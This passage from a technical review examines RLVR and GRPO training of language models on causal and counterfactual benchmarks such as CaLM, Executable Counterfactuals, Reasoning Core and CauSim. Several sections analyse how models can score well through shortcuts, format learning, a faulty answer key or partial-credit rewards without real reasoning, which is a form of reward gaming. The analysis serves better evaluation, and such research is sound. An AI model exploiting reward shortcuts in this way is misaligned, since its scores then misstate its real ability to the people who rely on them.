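GRPO also beat SFT on CaLM with four other starting models, though by very different margins. With a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO scored 86.1% and SFT scored 56.0%. The scores were 58.5% and 49.3% with a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 51.1% and 41.1% with Mistral-7B. These three models are too close in size for size alone to explain such different results. With a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 91.6%, slightly less than with the 14B model.

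### How much of the gain is format?

Some of the untrained models' scores are too low to measure causal reasoning. Qwen3-235B averaged 5.9% and answered none of the questions about controlled direct effects correctly, although some of these require only subtracting one stated probability from another. Llama-3.3-70B scored 1% on necessity and 1% on sufficiency. It is more likely that the models' answers didn't fit the expected format or the exact-match scoring than that the models couldn't subtract.

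The 14B model's improvement during the initial SFT fits this explanation. Its score on necessity rose from 1.4% to 78.8%, and on sufficiency from 6.6% to 71.4%. These two gains account for about 20 of the 24 points by which its average score rose. Its scores on the effect on the treated and the natural direct effect fell. A few examples probably taught it what kind of answer to give to the questions about bounds.

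Answers to those questions may also be easy to guess. Without confounding, the lower bound is 0 whenever the treatment doesn't make the outcome more likely. The upper bound of the probability of necessity is 1 whenever avoiding the outcome without treatment is at least as likely as having it with treatment. A model that always answered 0 for lower bounds and 1 for upper bounds could therefore be right quite often, and scoring that rule on the test set would show how often.

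Format is a weaker explanation for GRPO's further gain, because the initial SFT had already taught the format. Chen and colleagues sorted each model's failures by type, and the percentages here are rough estimates from their figures. At the shared starting point, about 27% of responses to CaLM questions failed in ways they call "unexpected", such as repeating text or giving irrelevant explanations, and after GRPO none did. Failures to identify the right adjustment variables fell from about 17% of responses to 3%.

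Roughly two-thirds of GRPO's gain thus corresponds to eliminating "unexpected" failures. The model still had to solve those questions once it stopped rambling, but it may already have been able to. The fall in adjustment errors is better evidence that it learned causal reasoning. That fall was concentrated in two quantities. Adjustment errors dropped from 62% of responses to 4% for the effect on the treated, and from 54% to 8% for the natural direct effect.

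Sign conventions may explain some of o3's low score. It got 84% of average-effect questions right but only 30% of questions about the effect on the treated, although the two calculations differ only in sign when there is no confounder. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% and 32%. An average-effect question asks what would happen if the treatment changed to a given value, and the answer is positive if that change makes the outcome more likely. A question about the effect on the treated asks what would have happened if treated people had not been treated, but the expected answer is still the effect of the treatment. A model that instead reports the effect of not being treated will have the sign reversed, even if it calculates the size correctly.

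A fairer comparison would give o3 the definitions and a few solved examples, then score the format, sign and size of its numerical answer separately.

### An answer key that contradicts its question

The question that Chen and colleagues use to introduce their dataset has a more serious problem with signs. The chance that "appearance" is high is 0.4358 among people with low traffic congestion and 0.0511 among those with high congestion, and nothing confounds the comparison. The question is whether, for people with low congestion, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. It would have been less likely by 0.3847, so the correct answer is no, but the answer key gives "yes" and 0.3847.

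The number is right. CaLM defines the effect on the treated as E(Y₁ − Y₀ | X = 1), the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it, among the treated. The treated here are the people with low congestion, so the effect is 0.4358 − 0.0511. But because the effect is positive, removing the treatment would have made the outcome less likely.

CaLM's own example handles this correctly. The children of high-income parents have an 11.12% chance of poor health, and the chance would have been 26.17% if their parents' income had been low. The difference is −0.1505, and the answer to whether poor health would have been more likely is yes. By the same convention, the answer to the traffic question is no, which is also what the question's plain meaning implies, so the answer key's "yes" is an error. The version that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 has the same answer key.

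The error probably comes from the solution template, which ends by answering yes because the effect is above zero. CaLM uses that rule for average effects, where it is correct. If CauGym's generator applied it to every question about the effect on the treated, the yes or no would be wrong in all of them, but one example isn't enough to show that it did. GRPO's score of 90.0% on this quantity doesn't rule it out, because the model would still score well if the training and test keys shared the error or if the scoring checked only the number.

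If the reward depends on both parts of the answer, training against such a key teaches the model to misread the question. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at the traffic question, six answer "no" and 0.3847, and two answer "yes" and 0.3847. The two "yes" answers are wrong but match the key, so they get an advantage of about +1.73, while the six correct answers get about −0.58. Over many such questions, the model would learn to say yes whenever the number is positive. Because the prompt names the quantity, the model could apply this rule only to questions about the effect on the treated and still answer average-effect questions correctly.

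The damage would be hard to notice, because the model's score would improve on a test with the same error. If asked whether patients who recovered on a drug would have been more likely to recover without it, such a model could calculate the drug's benefit correctly and then wrongly answer yes. SFT would have a similar problem, since DeepSeek-R1 would have had to write reasoning that reached the wrong answer.

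### Five tests against shortcuts

Chen and colleagues made five more test sets of 700 questions each by modifying CaLM questions. The GRPO averages for rephrased questions and for questions without the task name come from scores that OpenCausaLab, the group behind CauGym, published with the trained model.

| Test set | Shared start | SFT | GRPO | Shortcut it should defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 47.0% | 62.2% | 88.0% | Recognising the template's wording |
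| Task name omitted | 33.9% | 39.5% | 90.2% | Choosing the formula by the quantity's name |
| Confounded cases only | 39.2% | 53.9% | 86.5% | Always subtracting two rates |
| Redundant facts | 50.1% | 66.3% | 92.0% | Using every number in the prompt |
| Missing facts | 51.9% | 54.4% | 86.5% | Always producing a number |

For the **Rephrased** test, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote each question, supposedly without changing its meaning. The GRPO-trained model's score dropped only slightly, which suggests that it had not just memorised the templates. But the rewritten traffic question printed in the paper leaves out the arrow from congestion to appearance and states that no other influences exist. According to the listed arrows, congestion has no effect, but a model that ignored them and subtracted would get 0.3847.

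In both the rewrite and the version without the task name, the question is also whether a high appearance would have become *less* likely, so the right answer is "yes". A model that had learned the faulty rule would answer both correctly, so these examples could not reveal the fault.

One test removes the line of the standard prompt that names the causal quantity, such as the effect of treatment on the treated, and rephrases the rest. The SFT model scored 30.7 points lower than on CaLM, while the GRPO model scored only about 3 points lower. This is the clearest sign that GRPO taught something SFT didn't. The GRPO model could recognise the quantity from the question alone.

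This ability was fragile, though. When Chen and colleagues repeated GRPO without the reward for the reasoning format, the model scored 94.1% on CaLM but only 65.1% without task names. They call the overall decline marginal. A third version, trained without the questions that use invented four-letter names, scored 89.1% on CaLM and 52.7% without task names. The invented names seem to have helped the model learn to read the question, although differences between training runs could account for part of the gap.

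This set contains only confounded cases, so it cannot detect a model that always adjusts or one that chooses its formula based on which probabilities are listed. The GRPO-trained model scored at least 84% on six of the seven quantities but only 57.2% on the natural direct effect, compared with 94.0% on CaLM. That calculation has to account for the mediator and the confounder at once, which the model evidently had not learned to do reliably.

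Chen and colleagues print a trace in which the GRPO model correctly calculates the indirect effect of exercise on sales performance through stress. The model identifies market demand as a confounder, calculates an indirect effect of 0.0176 at one level of demand and 0.0227 at the other, and weights them by 0.1658 and 0.8342 to get 0.0219. The method is valid and the model carries it out in full, though the probabilities given in the prompt would have helped the model find it.

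**Redundant facts.** Each question contains two true but irrelevant probabilities. The GRPO-trained model was barely affected, so it does not just use every number it is given. In the printed example, however, the irrelevant facts come last and both are about a variable that plays no part in the effect, so a model could discard them by matching names. A harder test would add numbers that a wrong method would use. In the original supplement question, the prompt could give the overall rates of good health, 0.60 and 0.40, alongside the rates for exercisers and non-exercisers. The model would then need the graph to decide which rates to use.

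**Missing facts.** Every question in this test lacks two necessary probabilities, and the prompt tells the model to output a set phrase if it cannot solve the problem. A program that always output the phrase would score 100%. The GRPO-trained model scored from 68.6% on the effect on the treated to 95.8% on the natural indirect effect, so it did not always output the phrase. But the test has no solvable questions with the same instruction, so it cannot show whether the model can tell solvable questions from unsolvable ones.

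The graphs in the five test sets have at most eight variables, fewer than the maximum in training. No test set reverses an arrow while keeping the numbers the same, so a model could do well on all five by choosing its formula from the listed probabilities alone.

### Results on other benchmarks

Three causal benchmarks from outside CaLM show how far the training carried over. The comparison is with the original 14B model, before any SFT.

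| Benchmark | Original model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 57.7% | 71.9% |
| CLEAR, on understanding causal graphs | 43.3% | 47.2% |
| CausalProbe-E, on causes and effects described in text | 80.3% | 80.5% |

The gain was large only on CLadder, the benchmark most similar to the training data. Both ask about average effects, effects on the treated, and natural direct and indirect effects, and CaLM took its three kinds of variable names from CLadder. The model may have improved without using adjustment, since the audit by Clarke and colleagues found that comparing two probabilities is enough to answer most of CLadder's average-effect questions. The trained model remained well below the 86.8% that the audit's random forest reached on newly generated CLadder questions.

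CLEAR tests more directly whether the model learned to use causal graphs. The model gained only 3.9 points on it, and its final score was well below the 60.5% that GPT-4 achieved in 2024. Scores on three mathematics benchmarks barely changed, averaging 72.7% before training and 72.9% after. GRPO seems to have taught the model to calculate a particular set of quantities from suitable probabilities, with little effect on its ability to work with causal graphs or to reason about causes described in ordinary text.

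## Executable Counterfactuals: inferring hidden values in programs

Neither RLCausal nor CauGym showed that RLVR can teach abduction. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had more success with short Python programs, each with a hidden input that the model must work out from an observed output. After RLVR on one kind of program, a 7-billion-parameter model also improved on other kinds and on word problems.

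### Questions that only sound counterfactual

Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many tests described as counterfactual require only intervention. If a question gives every relevant fact, the model has nothing to infer by abduction. It can substitute the new value and calculate forward, as it would for any new problem.

One example in Executable Counterfactuals is a study that had GPT-4 do arithmetic in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. The question uses an unusual base, but there is no earlier case whose hidden conditions the model must carry over. The paper puts CounterBench in the same group because the benchmark's questions give the whole causal graph. It also acknowledges that many of the studies it criticises were about robustness or bias and were not designed to test counterfactuals in the causal sense.

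The looser meaning of "counterfactual" is still in use. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, answer an altered version, then undo the alteration and answer again. The first and last answers should match. The task involves no hidden state, and a model can pass by repeating its first answer. Lin and colleagues also used agreement between the first and last answers as a reward for GRPO, but had to stop training early to keep models from learning to repeat themselves.

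### A program with a hidden input

This small program works like the ones in the dataset:

```
def f(x, r):
    if r < 5:
        y = x + r
    else:
        y = x * r
    return y % 10
```

The last line returns the remainder when y is divided by 10, which is the final digit of y. The hidden value r is a whole number from 1 to 9. The model gets the program, the value of x and the output, and has to say what the output would have been if x had been different and r had stayed the same.

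| r | Output when x = 3 | Output when x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 |

If the output was 8 when x was 3, r must be 6, so the output would have been 6 with x = 6. In the intervention version, the question includes the value of r, so the model can ignore the observed output and run the program once with the new x.

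If the output was 7, r could be 4 or 9. With x = 6, the output would have been 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the correct answer is the set {0, 4}. But with x = 8, both values of r give 2, so there is only one correct answer even though r is unknown.

Vashishtha and colleagues create this ambiguity on purpose by ending their training programs with a remainder operation. They score the answers in two ways. Exact match requires the whole set and nothing else, while F1 gives partial credit:

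| Model's answer when {0, 4} is correct | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| All ten digits | 0 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.33 |

The correct set of answers can depend on which values r may take. If r could be at most 8, the only correct answer here would be 0. Vashishtha and colleagues print three test prompts for counterfactual code questions, and none of them gives a range for the hidden values. A model could therefore reason correctly about some of these questions and still list too many or too few answers.

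### From templates to five tests

To produce varied programs, Vashishtha and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet draft templates, which they checked by hand. Some slots in a template hold an operator or a number, and others hold a condition or a whole branch of code, so two programs from the same template can follow different logic. A filter removes near-duplicates. The correct answers come from running the finished programs.

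The training set has 5,500 questions, all about if-else programs with at most one level of nesting. One test uses new programs of the same kind. The other four differ from the training set in a stated way:

- **Longer code** has more statements and more deeply nested if-else conditions.
- **Several hidden values** means three unknown inputs instead of one, along with simple for-loops.
- **While-loops** repeat a block of code until some condition fails, which no training program does.
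- **Word problems** describe everyday purchases in ordinary language, with one cost left out.

### How much harder the counterfactual versions were

Each test also has an intervention version, which reveals the hidden values. Vashishtha and colleagues report that the newest models they tested in 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini, dropped in accuracy by 25 to 40% from the intervention versions to the counterfactual ones. On code, o4-mini was nearly perfect when given the hidden values, but it got an exact match on only 42.3% of questions when it had to infer several of them. Models without extended reasoning mostly scored below 10% on counterfactual questions about while-loops, although some scored above 70% on the intervention versions. On word problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.1% on the intervention versions to 68.6% on the counterfactual ones, and Llama-3.3-70B's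 fell from 95.1% to 82.2%.

Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the failures to the abduction step. But a model can know that it has to infer r and still fail, because the counterfactual version takes more work. The model has to find every r that fits, rerun the program for each one and list all the results, while the intervention version takes a single run.

The missing ranges may make questions with several hidden values harder, since many combinations of three numbers can produce the same output. They can't have made most of the questions about longer code unanswerable, since o4-mini got an exact match on 90.2% of them.

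### Training on if-else code alone

Vashishtha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For SFT, they used worked solutions written by a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For RLVR, they used GRPO with 24 attempts per question and exact match as the reward. These are the results for the 7B model, with the SFT teacher for comparison. The code scores are exact matches, averaged over three responses per question.

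| Test | Before training | SFT | RLVR | SFT's 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-else, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| Longer code | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 77.9% |
| Several hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% | 47.9% |
| While-loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% | 63.1% |
| Word problems | 39.0% | 12.9% | 46.3% | 60.7% |

RLVR beat SFT on every test at this size and nearly matched the teacher on if-else code. The F1 score on if-else code, which gives credit for incomplete lists, also rose from 38.8 to 81.7, so the improvement did not come only from learning to list more than one answer.

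The paper's claim that SFT does not transfer is too strong for the 7B model. SFT raised the model's scores on longer code and on problems with several hidden values. Its score fell by about six questions out of 480 on while-loops, and fell sharply only on word problems.

The transfer from RLVR also has limits. RLVR more than doubled the model's while-loop score, but the model still got over nine in ten questions wrong, while the teacher scored 63.1%. One possible reason is that tracing a loop for several possible values of r takes a lot of text, and RLVR cut off responses at 2,000 tokens during training. The tests allowed 16,000, but the model had been trained to finish early.

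At 1.5B, SFT scored 44.4% on the training task and RLVR scored 20.2%. The model scored only 5.3% before training, so GRPO had few correct attempts to reinforce. RLVR scored higher than SFT on the other four tests, although the model scored below 5% on while-loops with either method.

As with CauGym, the amount of practice differed between RLVR and SFT. The model being trained made 576,000 attempts during RLVR, while the teacher made at most 44,000 to produce the SFT data. About 11% of the SFT solutions had final answers that did not exactly match the correct ones.

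### Word problems that scaling can solve

Vashishtha and colleagues give a word problem in which Ravi orders lunch for an office. Each tray costs $68 less a 14% discount, plus an unstated service fee. Six trays cost $353.88, and the question is what eleven would have cost.

The intended solution starts by finding the fee. Without the fee, six trays cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88. The remaining $3.00 is the fee for six trays, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would have cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

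But every part of the bill is proportional to the number of trays, so a model can get $648.78 by multiplying $353.88 by 11/6, without working out the fee or even reading the price. This shortcut would fail if the $3.00 were a flat charge for the whole order, since eleven trays would then cost $646.28. The dataset includes both flat and per-item charges, and scoring them separately would show whether models had learned to scale the total.

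Whether scaling counts as a shortcut is debatable. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, prove that if the hidden value can be recovered exactly from the observed case, the counterfactual answer can be computed directly from the observed values. A model can then apply the hidden value to the counterfactual case without stating it. They trained small transformers from scratch to do this with number sequences. Multiplying by 11/6 does the same for Ravi's fee, but it is valid only because the fee is charged per tray. A model that scales every bill has not used that fact.

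The 7B model made a modest gain of 7.3 points on word problems. Before training, it solved only 60.4% of the problems even when told the hidden cost, so part of the gain may come from better arithmetic.

SFT's collapse may also have little to do with counterfactuals. The teacher scored 75.3% when told the hidden cost, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 88.5%. The smaller models may have copied a response style that works badly on word problems in general. Testing them on the intervention versions would show whether SFT damaged their abduction or a more basic skill.

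### What the judge counted as good planning

To see how training had changed the reasoning, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate traces from 1 to 5 on planning and execution. The planning score measures whether the model works backwards to the hidden value and then forwards to the new output. The execution score measures whether it simulates the code and calculates correctly.

Models trained with RLVR had the highest planning scores on all four code tests. Their execution scores dropped sharply on programs with while-loops or several hidden values, so Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that RLVR taught a general strategy and that calculation errors limit its success. SFT models' planning scores fell on unfamiliar tasks. Among untrained models, larger ones executed better but did not plan better, and the 7B model scored higher on planning than the 72B model on longer code and while-loops.

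However, the judge's instructions favor one way of inferring r. A response must set up an equation for the hidden value to get full marks, and it gets the lowest score if it starts by listing every possible r. Vashishtha and colleagues describe such listing as a failure, but trying every value and keeping those that reproduce the observation is a valid form of abduction. The table for the small program above gives the set {4, 9} by this method.

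For some programs, it is hard to avoid trying values. In the while-loop example that Vashishtha and colleagues print, a loop runs x times and builds up two totals. After each round, it subtracts 5 from the first total if that total is larger than the second. The output is 36 when x is 10, which gives the equation

2r − k = 9

where k is the number of times the loop subtracts 5. But k depends on r. Since k lies between 0 and 10, a whole-number r must be between 5 and 9, and finding the right one means running the loop for the candidates. Only r = 9 works, with nine subtractions. With x = 8, the output would then have been 23.

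So a low planning score can mean that a model ignored the observation, or that it inferred r by a method the judge penalised. On two tests, the 72B model had lower planning scores than the 7B model but more exact matches, as we would expect if it more often listed values and did so successfully. RLVR's 2,000-token limit may also have pushed models towards equations, which are usually shorter. A better rating would first check whether the model used the observation to rule out values of r, and treat the choice of method separately.

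It is also unclear whether the written plan produces the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that RLVR made Qwen2.5 models more accurate on a set of other reasoning tasks without reliably making their answers depend more on the reasoning they wrote. Researchers could test this on the Executable Counterfactuals programs by replacing the inferred r in a trace with another value and checking whether the final answer changes to match.

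### Why RLVR did better here than on RLCausal

The two studies share two authors, Hongyuan Mei and Hao Peng, and both trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, but their counterfactual tasks differ in several ways.

RLCausal's answers are probabilities. In the small program, the model only has to work out that r could be 4 or 9. A question in RLCausal's style would also give how common each value of r is, and the model would also have to weigh the possibilities accordingly. If 4 were three times as common as 9, the answer would be a 75% chance of 0 and a 25% chance of 4.

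RLCausal's causal models are also larger than the if-else programs. Lu and colleagues count up to 30 relevant variables in the twin networks for RLCausal's hardest counterfactual questions, whereas a typical if-else program has one hidden number and a few lines of code.

Executable Counterfactuals and RLCausal both score answers strictly. A model can often reach the right set of whole numbers in a few steps on Executable Counterfactuals, but an error anywhere in RLCausal's longer calculations can make the final probability wrong.

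The model's ability before training probably mattered most. The untrained 7B model got 13.9% of the if-else questions exactly right, so GRPO could reinforce its successful attempts at working backwards. Lu and colleagues found no such attempts in the RLCausal responses they read, and a model could probably earn the reward on most of those training questions without working backwards. In Executable Counterfactuals, the answer is a particular set of numbers that depends on r, so ignoring the observed output is much less likely to work.

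### A later extension with larger programs

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) extends the approach to causal models that a language model writes as Python programs, adding one variable at a time. It scores ambiguous counterfactuals more leniently, accepting any one of the possible outcomes, so a model could answer either 0 or 4 in the earlier example. A model is therefore rewarded even if it finds only one hidden value that fits. However, it has to predict all the variables in the program, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

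Their training used SFT rather than RLVR, but on the model's own correct solutions instead of a teacher's. A 3B model's accuracy on intervention and counterfactual questions rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new programs with nonsense names, and from 18.3% to 31.1% on medical programs, which it had not trained on. SFT can therefore transfer to unfamiliar content, and the weak transfer in Executable Counterfactuals may be partly due to its use of a teacher's solutions. Without this training, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% and 60.9% on the same two sets, so the small model came close to it only on the kind of program it had trained on.

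## Reasoning Core and causal simulators: widening the range of tasks

A model trained on questions from one generator can learn patterns that the generator leaves in them, as happened with CLadder. Training on more varied tasks could reduce this problem, depending on what varies. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), a study of environments for agents that handle both images and text, points out that researchers mostly measure variety by task descriptions and subject areas. These measures may not reflect the range of abilities a model has to learn.

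### Wording, graph structure and mechanism

A generator of causal questions can vary the wording, the causal graph, or the mechanisms (the rules that compute each variable from its causes). Each kind of variation makes different shortcuts less effective.

| What varies | A shortcut it can remove | A shortcut it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and names | Rejecting a hypothesis because of its letters or phrasing, as in Corr2Cause | Always subtracting two stated rates |
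| Graph structure | Always subtracting, or always adjusting | Scaling every bill in proportion, as with Ravi's trays |
| Mechanism | Scaling every bill | Relying on a phrase that usually goes with "no" |

Variety removes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the cue and the answer. CLadder's many stories did not break that link, because the order and size of the probabilities still predicted many of the answers.

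Some evidence from agents that are not language models suggests that different kinds of task variety have different effects. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), training on more layouts and training on more assignments of objects had similar effects on transfer to new tasks. Varying the tasks' topology had a different effect, because each topology had its own order of steps to learn.

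### Reasoning Core's two causal tasks

*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a suite of generators for RLVR that covers planning, logic, grammar, equations and causal reasoning. A second paper with the same main title (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) lists 28 families of tasks. Two of them use random Bayesian networks, which are graphs with a probability table for each variable. One covers association questions and the other covers intervention questions, but there is no counterfactual task.

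The generator varies the graph, the number of variables and the number of values each can take, but it hardly varies the wording. Some probability tables follow a "noisy-OR" rule, in which each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, or the corresponding "noisy-AND" rule. A program works out the answer by exact inference, as in RLCausal.

One intervention example has the graph X00 → X01 → X02. The model is told that X02 has been set to 0 and that X00 is observed to be 1, and it must give the probabilities for X01. When X00 is 1, X01 is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, and this doesn't change because setting X02 gives no information about X01. A model that treated the setting as an observation would put the probability that X01 is 0 at 98.7%, because X02 is far more often 0 when X01 is 0 than when it is 1.

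The example therefore detects a model that confuses observing a variable with setting it, but not one that skips the sentence about the intervention and copies the correct row of the table. Detecting the second kind of model requires a question about a variable that the intervention affects.

The verifier scores answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Close answers therefore earn partial credit, which is useful because the prompts round their probabilities. In the printed association example, calculating from the stated numbers gives 22.3%, but the stored answer is 22.7%. RLCausal's verifier, which compares answers after rounding to two decimals, would reject the correctly calculated 22.3%.

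However, partial credit can also reward a model for avoiding the calculation. Suppose the reward were one minus the divergence, measured in bits. In the association example, answering 50–50 would score 0.94, while ignoring the observation and answering 70–30 would score 0.83. A model whose failed calculations all ended at 70–30 would have to calculate correctly about 65% of the time to score better than by always answering 50–50.

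A single number controls the difficulty of each task, for instance by changing the number of variables. This number can take any value, and the generator rounds at random where it needs a whole number, so 3.4 variables would mean three in 60% of questions and four in the rest. The generator also limits how often the same answer label appears in a batch. This helps avoid the imbalance in Corr2Cause, where "no" was usually the right answer, but it does not balance the answers within each type of graph.

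Lacombe and colleagues tested GPT-5 without training it on the tasks, using 200 questions per task at difficulty 0 and 200 at difficulty 5. They report the scores in a bar chart and give no figures for the two causal tasks. They conclude that all the tasks challenge GPT-5 and that most are harder at difficulty 5. The chart shows average rewards, which differ from accuracy when close answers earn credit. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

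The 2026 experiments trained models on Reasoning Core data through pre-training, where a model first learns to predict text, and instruction tuning, rather than reinforcement learning. Lacombe and colleagues pre-trained a 56-million-parameter model and instruction-tuned a 68-million-parameter one. They combined 500 million tokens of other text with up to 500 million tokens of Reasoning Core data. With the added data, both models assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers on PlatinumBench, a set of 15 reasoning tasks. Adding half as much Reasoning Core data as other text seemed to work best. The models that saw more Reasoning Core data also trained on more text in total, which could account for some of the improvement.

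They leave RLVR to future work because broad tasks take many more attempts to learn than templated ones, so a small experiment could underestimate their value. Breadth can also make a task too hard for a model to start learning. Lu and colleagues found that a model must get some calculations right before RLVR can reinforce them.

### Simulators written by a language model

Reasoning Core's mechanisms are all probability tables. CauSim, by Astorga and colleagues, has more varied mechanisms because a language model writes them as Python functions. In one, the variable mevu takes its truth value from another variable, BELU, and random noise determines whether that value is written as T/F or Y/N. For these programs, the language model is prompted to use meaningless names and not to write mathematical models.

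To add a variable to a program, GPT-5 first chooses the variable's causes and effects, then writes its function and updates the functions of the variables it affects. A separate program checks that the graph has no cycles, that each variable has its own independent noise, and that the code runs. Building step by step matters for large programs. When asked to write a connected 20-variable program all at once, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts and Qwen2.5-7B in 5.

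The graphs vary much less than the mechanisms. The main experiments use only three shapes: chains, several causes with one shared effect, and layers in which arrows run only to the next layer. The held-out nonsense and medical programs have the same three shapes, so high scores on them would not show that a model can handle unfamiliar graph shapes.

Astorga and colleagues started the 3B model's SFT with two-variable programs and moved on to four, six and eight variables. After each stage, the improved model wrote the solutions for the next stage. With 64,800 questions in every case, this worked better than training only on the smallest or largest programs. It also worked better than having the original model write all the solutions in advance, probably because the improved model could solve more of the large programs.

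These results are for questions that differ more from the training programs. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and ASIA, CANCER and SURVEY are standard example networks.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical models described in prose | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| Programs based on GSM8K | 33.1% | 39.6% |
| GSM8K problems in prose, with some details missing | 13.8% | 19.4% |
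| ASIA | 4.0% | 15.5% |
| CANCER | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| SURVEY | 1.0% | 5.5% |

The medical result is the strongest evidence against a shortcut based on wording, because the model trained only on nonsense code. Another copy, trained on prose descriptions of nonsense causal models, reached only 19.4% on the medical questions, even though those questions were also in prose. Training on code and then prose gave 34.4%, but used twice as many training questions.

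Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. Before training, the model answered only 31% of the single-variable medical intervention questions correctly. These questions require no calculation because the intervention sets the only variable, so many of the failures probably had little to do with causal reasoning.

Training also seems to have improved the model's consistency more than it expanded the range of problems it could solve. When Astorga and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of several attempts was right, the score on ASIA rose only from 22.0% to 23.5%. Gains on the other outside benchmarks were similarly small by this measure.

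### More causal models or more kinds of mechanism?

To test whether a language model's varied mechanisms are worth the trouble, Astorga and colleagues also trained on programs from two simple generators. In one, each variable with causes was the logical OR of those causes and its noise, and in the other it was their XOR, which is true when an odd number of inputs are true. These are the accuracies on counterfactual questions:

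| Test | Untrained | OR programs | XOR programs | Language model's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.4% | 30.7% | 31.1% | 33.0% |
| ASIA | 6% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| CANCER | 8% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| SURVEY | 4% | 5% | 2% | 6% |

A generator with a single mechanism can leave a shortcut. If all the noise comes from fair coins, an OR variable with two independent causes is true seven times in eight, so guessing "true" is usually right. Programs with varied mechanisms make this shortcut much less useful.

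The language model's programs gave the best score on every test, but their advantage was large only on ASIA, a single network with 100 counterfactual questions. The simple generators produced most of the improvement on GSM8K. The simple generators also used random graphs instead of CauSim's three shapes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mechanism. It also did not include a hand-written generator that mixes many mechanisms, which would be a fairer baseline.

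Adding more programs of the same kind made almost no difference. With the number of questions fixed, training on 20 programs gave a score of 26.0% on new nonsense programs, and training on 180 gave 25.6%. On medical programs, the scores were 25.1% and 25.0%. The number of distinct causal models is therefore a poor measure of variety when the same generator produces them all.

Astorga and colleagues do not claim that their models learned causal mechanisms. They acknowledge that the models could answer generated questions correctly by relying on templates or other regularities, and they suggest testing on families of graphs and functions not used in training.

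### Adaptive difficulty and 400 environments

The best evidence that varied tasks help in RLVR comes from outside causal reasoning. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments, including sorting, Sudoku, integration and programming competition problems. Each environment adjusts its difficulty to the model, starting at level 0 and adding a harder level whenever at least 90% of the model's recent attempts at the top level are correct. Once there are more than four levels, it drops the easiest.

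This keeps more questions in the range where some attempts succeed and others fail, which GRPO-style training needs. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only the two easiest levels of a sorting task, it mastered them and stopped learning. When they used levels from 0 to 100, too few problems were suitably difficult. When they trained models on 256 environments at once, the top level after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12 across environments, so no single fixed setting would have suited every task.

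Adaptive difficulty alone would not remove a causal shortcut. If a model can get 97% of questions right by comparing two probabilities, it passes the 90% threshold without learning to adjust. Adding variables may not help if the same comparison still works. The harder levels would have to include more graphs on which the shortcut fails.

RLVE's sorting environment limits partial credit by setting the reward to the share of numbers in the right position, raised to the tenth power. A list that is 90% right therefore earns only 0.35. Under the same rule, the 50–50 answer in the Reasoning Core example would earn 0.54 instead of 0.94.

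To test the effect of variety, Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 50 others. All four models did better with more environments. Even one environment can generate unlimited problems, so the amount of data does not explain this. But the single environment was multiplication, and each larger collection added particular skills to the one before, so the gains may also depend on which environments were included. Training on several collections of each size would separate this effect from that of the number of environments.

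They also trained on all 400 environments, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original RLVR data. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logical reasoning rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training added only 0.49 points, even though it used more than three times as much computing power. Some of that difference may be because the problems in the environments were new to the model. In a second comparison, starting from a model with no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model scored about two points higher after training with RLVE than after training on a large mathematics dataset.

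None of the 400 environments has a name that refers to causal graphs, interventions or counterfactuals. The closest tasks include ordering the points of a directed graph to follow its arrows and calculating expected values. RLVE is therefore evidence for training on varied tasks in general, but it doesn't show whether those tasks should include causal ones.

Reasoning Core includes causal tasks, but Lacombe and colleagues never trained a model without them for comparison. No study appears to have isolated what causal tasks contribute to a mixed suite. Researchers could do so by training one copy of a model on the full suite and another on a version that replaces the Bayesian tasks with an equal amount of other material, then testing both on causal questions from a different generator. Training a third copy with the association task but without the intervention task would help separate the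 effect of practice in causal reasoning from that of practice in probability.

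## CausaLab and other environments where the model runs experiments

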